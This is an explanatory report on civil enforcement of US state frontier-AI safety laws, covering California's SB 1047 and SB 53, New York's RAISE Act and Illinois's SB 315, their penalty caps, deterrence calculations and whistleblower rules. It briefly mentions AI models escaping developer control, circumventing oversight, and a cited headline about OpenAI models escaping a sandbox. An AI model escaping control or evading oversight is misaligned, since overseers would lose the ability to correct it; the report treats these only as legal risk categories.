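# Civil liability and whistleblower protections for frontier AI developers: enforcement by attorneys general and labour commissioners

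## Which laws bind frontier developers, and who enforces them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. US states decide which companies their safety laws cover by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Three states have enacted such laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). An earlier California bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. As of early December 2026, only SB 53 is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

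Congress has passed no equivalent law, and a federal statute could displace some or all of the state laws. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois cited federal inaction as a reason for signing his state's law, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

These laws address rare and very large harms. The three enacted ones all define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives one patient dangerous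 medical advice falls outside the definition, and anyone suing over it has to rely on older, more general law.

### Civil enforcement and the officials who carry it out

States enforce these laws mainly through civil actions, in which a public official sues the company and asks a court for a penalty or an order, not a prison sentence. The official usually has to show only that a violation is more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 5310* reproduces a typical clause from another field, under which California's Attorney General sues in the name of the people, must meet that civil standard, and can subpoena witnesses and records while preparing the case.

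An attorney general can sue before anyone is harmed, for instance when a company fails to publish a safety document, and the penalty goes to the state. A private plaintiff normally must have suffered a loss, and keeps the damages. The New York and Illinois acts expressly create no private right of action, so members of the public cannot sue a developer for breaking them. People injured by a model keep any claims they already had, because all three enacted laws preserve existing rights and remedies.

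The attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, and in all three states voters elect that officer separately from the governor. Other government lawyers can also sue for many civil penalties. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, for example, lets any district attorney, county counsel or city attorney sue under California's false-advertising law. But SB 53's enforcement clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows a penalty action "brought only by the Attorney General". If the attorney general's office lacks the staff for a case or chooses not to pursue it, no local prosecutor can bring it instead.

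A labour commissioner enforces employment law and handles complaints from individual workers. An employee who believes their employer dismissed or demoted them for reporting a danger can complain to the commissioner instead of going straight to court. The commissioner then investigates and can order a remedy. Under SB 1047, California's Labor Commissioner would also have received employees' warnings about dangerous models, as would the Attorney General. SB 53 does not name the Labor Commissioner as a recipient of such warnings, but it provides for administrative proceedings and citations over retaliation, which the office ordinarily handles.

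### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024 and the Senate the next day. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), coverage depended only on the model, regardless of the developer's revenue. The bill covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered developers that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune such a model (train it further on new data).

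Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and every copy under its control. It would have had to write a safety and security protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. It would have had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would have had to send the Attorney General an annual compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

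SB 1047 also contained a general duty of reasonable care and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company could have filed every document on time and still have broken the law through carelessness. None of the three enacted laws contains either provision.

The bill never took effect. It remains the natural point of comparison because its text contains, in one place, every enforcement tool that states have since adopted, dropped or argued about:

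- civil penalties that rise with the cost of the training compute;
- injunctions, damages and punitive damages;
- protection for employees who report dangers;
- a clause making void any contract term that shifts a developer's liability to its customers.

It even told courts when to look past a corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because of its coverage. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system ran in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he wanted regulation based more firmly on evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California could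 not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not criticise the penalties, the whistleblower rules or the clause on contracts in the message.

The law California passed a year later kept the compute threshold but dropped many of the enforcement provisions.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Three people led the work: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues,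 2025) on June 17, 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that developers should publish more about their safety practices and outsiders should be able to check what they publish. To that end, it favoured whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

The report addresses Newsom's complaints about both thresholds and evidence. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised the state to keep revising them. They argued that policy can rest on modelling and historical comparison as well as on observed harm, since the damage from a nuclear weapon can be predicted without seeing one explode. They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic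 had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. However, none of the report's eight principles proposes a penalty or a rule of liability.

SB 53 follows the report closely. Its findings cite the report and copy the fourth principle word for word, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

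The act has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Such a developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, carries the heavier duties:

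- It must publish a frontier AI framework, the document that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it.
- Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and their results.
- It must send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

Few companies meet both thresholds today, though KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) expects that the number could rise rapidly by 2030.

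SB 53 prescribes the topics that a large developer's framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the company, but a company that departs from its own framework breaks the law. This is a much narrower basis for a lawsuit than a duty of reasonable care. It also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep commitments few and vague, so that they are hard to break.

Earlier drafts would have given the Attorney General more information. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that one version required independent audits from 2030 and sent incident reports to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the audits and redirected the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Developers must now report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death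 or serious injury. As a result, the Attorney General, who alone can sue over a missing report, is no longer the official who would notice that it is missing.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The legislature then passed the agreed changes in a separate bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

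The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that adopts California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and nearly all the duties it imposes. The differences are mostly of degree. A developer must describe its practices "in detail" and report an incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write its own rules and must consider passing what it receives to the Attorney General. The act has no whistleblower section.

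Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). The act uses the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and restores an audit requirement that California had twice failed to enact. Starting on January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same date, a year after the rest of the act takes effect.

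METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the audit as procedural because the auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. That may be enough for an enforcement lawyer, since failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. Incident reports in Illinois go directly to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, which avoids the gap created by California's redrafting.

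### The four laws side by side

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Never took effect; veto of September 29, 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost, or of costly fine-tuned versions | Frontier developers (above 10^26 FLOP), with most duties on large ones (revenue above $500 million) | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in SB 53 |
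| **Main duties** | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care, annual audit, incident reports | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | As in SB 53, with a more detailed framework and a disclosure statement on file | As in SB 53, with an annual independent audit and a disclosure statement on file |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
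| **Who sues** | Attorney General | Attorney General only, for penalties; employees may sue over retaliation | Attorney General | Attorney General only, for penalties |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for covered employees | None in the act | Yes, for covered employees |

The row on lawsuits leaves out an agency's power to impose penalties without first suing in court. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement, naming its owners and contacts, before it may operate a frontier model in Illinois or New York. If the statement is missing or false, the agency that administers the state's act can impose a daily penalty after notice and a hearing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes violations of SB 315 as enforceable exclusively by the Attorney General, which is right for the main penalties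 but not for this one.

A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clauses in all three enacted laws apply only to large frontier developers. If a smaller developer ignores these duties, the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under the act and would need another law to bring a case.

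## Civil penalties: a share of training cost or a fixed cap

State legislators have tried two ways of capping civil penalties for frontier developers. SB 1047 used a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so the cap would have risen as models became more expensive. The three enacted laws use fixed dollar amounts, starting at $1 million for a violation. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 would have covered, the cap would have been $10 million, ten times as much.

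### The SB 1047 formula

Section 22606(a)(1) of the California Legislature's bill would have let the Attorney General recover, for a first violation, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. The bill based this cost on the average market rate for cloud compute (chips rented from a data-centre operator) at the time of training, rather than what the developer actually paid, so the cap would have been the same whether a company owned its data centres or rented.

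The percentages applied only where the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to amount to a "critical harm", so an injury to one person would have been enough. But if a developer failed to publish its safety protocol and the failure caused no such harm or threat, the clause allowed no penalty. The Attorney General could still have asked for an injunction and legal costs.

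Harm was a condition of the penalty under SB 1047, but its severity did not affect the cap. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* describes the penalties as scaled to the severity of the harm, but the bill's text contains no such scale. For a given model, the cap was the same whether the violation damaged one computer or killed a thousand people. A court could have ordered less than the cap for minor harm, and the Attorney General could have also sought damages and punitive damages for grave harm.

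The bill set fixed penalties for auditors and for companies that rent out large computing clusters: $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and no more than $10 million in total for related violations. It set no such cap for developers.

### A worked example

A model that takes exactly 10^26 operations to train would be at the threshold in all four laws. The Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a large training run achieves 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

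- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the training compute costs about $139 million.
- The cap is then about $13.9 million for a first violation (10%) and $41.7 million for a later one (30%).

The result depends heavily on the hourly price of chips. Cloud companies charge much more for chips on demand than for chips reserved a year ahead, and the bill did not specify which chips or contracts to include in the average. At $4 an hour, the two caps double to about $28 million and $83 million. Below $1.44 an hour, the run costs less than $100 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

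Newer models cost more to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had spent roughly $490 million training Grok 4. If that figure is taken as the cloud price, the caps would have been $49 million and $147 million. SB 53 would cap a penalty against xAI for one violation at $1 million, or about 0.2% of the estimated training cost.

### What counts as training cost

The penalty was calculated from the computing power "used to train the covered model". The bill did not define that phrase further, so several large items were left open to dispute.

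Developers run many experiments before a big training run, and sometimes abandon a large run partway through. An attorney general would argue that the finished model could not exist without this work, while the developer would reply that an abandoned run trained a different model. New York's legislators settled the same question in their own bill by counting only "the final training run", according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). That rule is clear but can exclude much of a developer's spending.

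Reinforcement learning makes the cap harder to calculate. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. They then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. SB 1047 treated "fine-tuning" separately from the original run, and a fine-tuned model became a covered model in its own right if the extra training was large enough. If a developer spends $139 million on the first stage and $60 million on reinforcement learning, the 10% cap could be $13.9 million (first stage only), $6 million (reinforcement learning only) or $19.9 million (both), and the bill's text supports an argument for each.

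The dispute would have mattered more for a company that fine-tuned someone else's model. If it spent $45 million on top of another developer's $139 million, its cap for a first violation would have been either $4.5 million or $18.4 million, depending on whether the other developer's spending counted. SB 53 avoids this kind of dispute when deciding which models it covers, because it counts the original run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The same wording in SB 1047's penalty clause would have answered most of the question.

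The cost of generating synthetic data probably falls outside the formula. Developers often have an existing model write training material for a new one, which can take a great deal of computing power. On a literal reading, this counts as using the old model, not training the new one. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the new model generates the attempts it learns from.

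Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, could have removed the penalty altogether. The small model gets much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) notes that developers often make the cheaper versions of their flagship models this way. SB 1047 covered modified copies of a large model, but a distilled model is a new model. The bill did not apply to it, however dangerous it was, if its own training took fewer than 10^26 operations.

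The cost of a given amount of computation also tends to fall as chips improve. SB 1047 based the cap on prices at the time of training, so a developer could not have lowered it by waiting for prices to fall. But an equally capable and equally dangerous model trained later would have cost less, and so had a lower cap.

Finally, the formula ignored the computing power that a model uses after training. Many models give better answers when they can spend longer on a problem, so a cheaply trained model may become more dangerous when a user pays for more computation. The version that New York's legislators passed in 2025 required developers to test whether a model could "be executed with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the danger, but it left such computation out of its definition of compute cost.

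A longer definition could have fixed most of these gaps, but a penalty based on training cost would still usually have required internal records and expert witnesses. SB 1047 let developers reasonably assess the cost themselves when deciding whether the bill covered their models, but it didn't specify who would assess the cost for the penalty. An attorney general has a simpler case under a fixed cap, because they only have to prove that a violation occurred and can then ask for a dollar amount.

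### New York's first draft and the move to dollars

New York also began by capping penalties at a percentage of training cost. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, modelled on SB 1047, in March 2025. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set the caps at 5% for a first violation and 15% for a later one.

Those percentages are half of California's, but the draft applied them to the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models, which is a larger base. It also had no harm condition, so a late document could in principle have led to the full 5% penalty. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, including $139 million on the model involved in the violation, the caps would have been $13.9 million and $41.7 million under SB 1047, and $50 million and $150 million under the New York draft.

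The draft addressed the problem of measurement by requiring the developer to report its updated total compute cost to the Attorney General every year and using the reported figure in the penalty clause. A developer could have lowered its cap by underreporting the cost, but the draft prohibited knowingly false statements in required documents.

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 used fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million instead of percentages. These are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the minimum training cost at which both SB 1047 and the New York bill began to apply. Whether or not legislators chose the numbers for that reason, they fixed the caps at the lowest amounts SB 1047's formula could produce. The caps were higher than under Bores's draft for developers that had spent less than $200 million in total on frontier models, and lower for those that had spent more.

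The agreement with Governor Hochul then cut both caps by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so the agreement kept a higher cap for repeat violations than she wanted. The same amendment defined a large developer by its revenue instead of its spending on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so training cost no longer affects anything in the New York law.

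California made a similar cut. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the amendments that legislators had made to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. One reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and another raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum penalty for the smallest company in that category therefore fell from 10% of annual revenue to 0.2%.

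| Version | First violation | Later violations | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the model's training compute cost | 30% | Harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | 5% of compute cost for all the developer's frontier models | 15% | None |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | Amount depends on severity |
| RAISE Act, final text | $1 million | $3 million each | Amount depends on severity |
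| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | $1 million each | Amount depends on severity |
| SB 315 as enacted | $1 million | $3 million each | Amount depends on severity |

All these figures are maximums. None of the three enacted laws sets a minimum, explains how a court should measure severity, or adjusts the amounts for inflation.

### How courts might count violations

The penalty clause of California's SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), makes a large frontier developer liable if it fails to publish or send a required document in compliant form, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The New York State Senate's text has the same four grounds. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* adds a fifth, failing to have the annual audit done. Latham & Watkins confirm that the signed act kept the bill's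 caps of $1 million and $3 million.

The penalty applies to each violation, but none of the laws defines where one violation ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release, then releases four models without the test. An attorney general would count four violations. The company would argue that it committed only one, because it made a single decision to stop testing. In California the maximum penalty would be $4 million for four violations and $1 million for one.

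New York and Illinois cap the penalty at $1 million per violation, or $3 million for a "subsequent" violation, but neither law defines "subsequent." If it means any later violation, the four releases could cost $10 million ($1 million plus three times $3 million). If it means a violation after a court has already found the company liable, the maximum is $4 million.

Neither state's main penalty clause increases the penalty for each day a violation continues. But both laws set a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid share of the cost of running the scheme. A company's lawyers could cite that section to argue that legislators knew how to create a daily penalty and chose not to for other failures. On that reading, an incident report filed a hundred days late would be a single violation, although a court could treat it as more severe because of the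 long delay.

The daily penalty is small. A company that operated without a statement for a full year would owe $365,000, less than the maximum for one missing transparency report.

The same conduct can violate the law in all three states, and none of the penalty clauses reduces a penalty to account for one paid elsewhere. Once all the relevant duties are in force, the four untested releases could cost up to $24 million if every disputed question is resolved in the states' favour: $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois.

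### What deterrence theory implies

Economists usually analyse penalties with a model that Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that is deciding whether to break a rule compares what it would gain with the penalty it can expect:

expected penalty = probability of being caught × penalty

If the company has a one-in-four chance of paying $1 million, its expected penalty is $250,000. Any gain above that makes the violation profitable.

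A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that a wrongdoer who often escapes liability should, when caught, pay the harm divided by the probability of being caught. If a violation does $10 million of harm and the authorities catch one violator in four, the penalty should be $40 million. A smaller penalty deters too little, while a larger one may lead companies to give up useful activities or spend too much on precautions.

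Suppose a developer can gain $10 million by skipping a test that its framework promises and releasing a model a week early. That is a modest sum for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, which takes in about $190 million in an average week. The table shows the probability of being caught at which the expected penalty would equal the gain, assuming one violation and the maximum penalty.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Chance of being caught needed to cancel a $10 million gain |
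|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York as passed in June 2025, first violation | $10 million | 100% |
| SB 1047, first violation, $139 million model | $13.9 million | 72% |
| SB 1047, first violation, $490 million model | $49 million | 20% |

On these numbers, the enacted laws would not deter a company from skipping a test, because it would come out $7 million to $9 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. But the SB 1047 rows assume that the violation met the bill's harm condition. Most skipped tests hurt nobody, and SB 1047 would have imposed no penalty without harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 penalizes the skipped test itself.

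If violations are equally likely to be caught under either bill, SB 1047's expected penalty for a first violation is higher than SB 53's only if more than about 7% of such violations cause harm or an imminent threat for the $139 million model, or about 2% for the $490 million model. Investigators are more likely to discover a violation after someone has been hurt, which lowers these thresholds. If they always caught the violations that cause harm or an imminent threat but only a quarter of the others, the thresholds would fall to about 1.9% and 0.5%. For a routine breach that almost never leads to harm, SB 53's smaller penalty may still be the stronger deterrent because it has no harm condition.

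The expected harm from a violation matters as much as the gain. If skipping a test adds one chance in a thousand of a $1 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 million. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, the penalty should then be $1 million if detection is certain, and $4 million if a quarter of violations are detected. SB 53's cap is not absurd on these assumptions. If the skipped test adds one chance in a hundred, the figures become $10 million and $40 million, close to the amounts that California and New York abandoned. Nobody can yet measure how much risk a particular breach adds, so people disagree about the right cap largely because they estimate that risk differently.

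### Penalties and the decision to report

A developer that reports an incident may also reveal a breach of its framework and risk a penalty for it. If the developer doesn't report the incident and the state finds out anyway, it faces penalties for both the breach and the missing report.

Suppose a company that cares only about penalties is sure to face a $1 million penalty if it reports. In California, its expected penalty for staying silent is $2 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, so it will stay silent if it thinks that chance is below 50%. In New York or Illinois, the failure to report may count as a later violation with a $3 million cap. The expected penalty for staying silent is then $4 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, and the company will report unless it thinks that chance is below 25%.

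Multiplying every cap by ten would not change either percentage. To encourage reporting, the penalty for concealment has to be high relative to the penalty for what the report reveals, and this ratio is higher in New York and Illinois than in California. A court or attorney general can raise it further by treating promptly reported breaches as less severe. All three laws allow this because they tie the penalty amount to severity.

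The size of the penalty also affects the chance of enforcement. A case about a developer's internal testing may require months of work and several experts. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General recover legal fees and costs, and would have put penalties into a fund for the office's enforcement work. Illinois also pays penalties into a fund connected with the Attorney General's office, but none of the three enacted penalty clauses provides for legal fees. When the state can win at most $1 million, a busy office has good reason to spend its time on other cases. A company that understands this will think it less likely to be caught and sued.

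### Penalties based on revenue, harm or gain

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission imposes the fine itself, whereas a US attorney general must first sue. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, according to METR.

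The two EU figures are equal for a company with €500 million in turnover. This is close to the $500 million at which a developer becomes "large" under the state laws, so nearly every company that can face a state penalty can also face the EU's 3%. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million. In the earlier example, a chance of about 3% of paying that amount would cancel the $10 million gain. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference between EU and state penalties, because one EU decision may cover conduct that a US state would divide into several violations.

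A court can look up a company's revenue much more easily than the cost of a training run, and revenue rises as the company grows. But revenue can be a poor guide to the size of an AI business. A penalty of 3 per cent of a conglomerate's turnover counts income from advertising or phones, while a well-funded laboratory may spend $1 billion on training before it sells anything. A penalty set as a share of training cost could penalise that laboratory, as could the EU's €15 million alternative, but the state penalty clauses could not because they apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

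A penalty tied to harm comes closest to what Polinsky and Shavell recommend. It works badly for catastrophic risk, because the state wants developers to act before any harm occurs, and because a disaster could cost more than the responsible company owns. A company worth $5 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one. Shavell has used this limit on liability elsewhere to argue for safety rules that apply before harm occurs, alongside liability afterwards.

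A penalty tied to gain is meant to make the violation unprofitable. Under federal criminal law, a court may fine an offender up to twice the gain from the crime or twice the loss it caused. An economist could estimate the extra sales from releasing a model early. The gain from hiding an incident would be much harder to calculate, since it consists mainly of avoiding bad publicity and regulation. Gain therefore works better as an alternative maximum than as the only one. A state could, for example, set the cap at $1 million or twice the gain, whichever is higher.

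### Arguments for low and high caps

In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, presents the industry's case against the $10 million and $30 million penalties that New York's legislature had passed. CCIA objected that the bill required "appropriate" safeguards without criteria for judging them and held developers responsible for what others did with their models. It predicted that projects that share their models openly would shut down or leave the state.

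These objections have some merit when a large penalty applies to a vague duty, because a developer that cannot tell what the law requires may withhold even harmless models. They are weaker against the final New York law, which dropped the duty to implement "appropriate" safeguards. A company has much less reason to fear a large penalty for lying about its own testing.

The better argument for low caps is that higher penalties would give developers more reason to keep the commitments in their frameworks few and vague, unless the legislature also prescribed more of the content. This argument does not apply to penalties for false statements or unreported incidents, because a company cannot escape its duties to be truthful and to report incidents by writing a weaker framework.

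Supporters of low caps can also argue that losing a case harms a developer beyond the penalty itself. A public finding that the developer ignored its own safety rules could alarm customers, insurers and investors, and give injured people evidence for their own lawsuits. This is plausible, but it depends on the attorney general bringing a case, and a company that settles without admitting wrongdoing may avoid most of the harm.

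One argument for higher caps is the size of the companies. A developer that has just crossed the $500 million annual revenue threshold earns $1 million in about 17.5 hours, and one with revenue of $10 billion earns it in less than an hour. When the governor signed SB 315, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul acknowledged that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the amount a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026).

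A low cap also limits a court's ability to distinguish between violations. If a serious but ordinary breach already deserves a $1 million penalty, a judge in California cannot impose a larger one on a company that concealed evidence of a coming disaster. With a higher maximum, courts could still impose small penalties for late reports, since the amount would depend on the severity of the violation.

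A legislature could keep the $1 million cap for late or incomplete documents and breaches of a framework, and set a much higher cap for deliberate concealment and violations that cause serious harm. SB 1047's harm condition would suit the higher cap, and a share of revenue would be easier to calculate than a share of training cost. This would preserve a penalty for breaches that hurt nobody, which SB 1047 lacked, without giving developers a strong new reason to promise less in their frameworks. It would also make California's penalty for hiding an incident clearly larger than the penalty for any violation the incident would reveal, which New York and Illinois achieve only in part.

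## What an attorney general must prove, and how the evidence is obtained

Before a court can order a penalty, the attorney general must prove that the developer broke a duty. SB 1047 would have let the state argue that a developer had been careless. Under SB 53, the state must show that a company failed to publish a document, failed to report an incident, made a false statement or departed from its own framework. Unlike Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Wiener ended one of his social media messages announcing the main text of SB 53 with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

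### Carelessness under SB 1047

Reasonable care is the standard that US courts apply in ordinary negligence cases. A company falls short of it by taking less care than a sensible company would have taken in its position. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident. If a $2 million test has one chance in a hundred of preventing a $500 million disaster, it is worth $5 million, and a careful developer runs it. If the chance is one in a thousand, the test is worth only $500,000, and the developer may skip it.

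Nobody can measure such probabilities well for frontier models, so a case built on the formula alone would become a contest between expert witnesses. In section 22606(b) of SB 1047, the California Legislature listed four considerations that are easier to prove, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
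- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risk of critical harm.

Because the quality of the protocol counted, a developer could not have protected itself by perfectly following a weak one. The rigour of its investigation counted too, so a company that never tested whether its model could help build a biological weapon would have gained little by saying it knew of no danger. Whether a developer had followed its protocol would often have been the easiest point to prove, because the bill separately required developers to implement the protocol as written and to make senior staff responsible for doing so.

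The comparison with other developers could have helped either side. It would have given a judge with no technical training something concrete to examine, and the state could have obtained every covered developer's protocol. But few companies train comparably powerful models, and if all of them are lax, each looks normal. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Under SB 1047, each of the four could have cited the other three's conduct in its own defence.

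The state could point to the words "not conclusive" in response. Negligence law has long allowed courts to find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry had not adopted them.

### Documents and statements under SB 53

The Attorney General does not have to prove carelessness, harm or causation under SB 53. In the text published by AGORA, the phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's findings, which impose no duties.

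Failure to publish a required document is the simplest violation to prove, since anyone can check the company's website. It is harder to prove that a published document is inadequate. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. A framework that omits a topic does not comply, but one that covers every topic might comply even if it gives a topic only two vague sentences.

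The framework has legal force because a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. METR describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding. The state must prove what the company committed to and that the company broke that commitment. The company is liable even if the commitment was stricter than anything the legislature would have required, and even if breaking it endangered no one, but a court must consider severity when it sets the penalty.

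SB 53 gives courts no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. The state could argue for the approach used in contract law, where courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The company would reply that a court should not penalise it for breaking a rule that nobody could have identified in advance.

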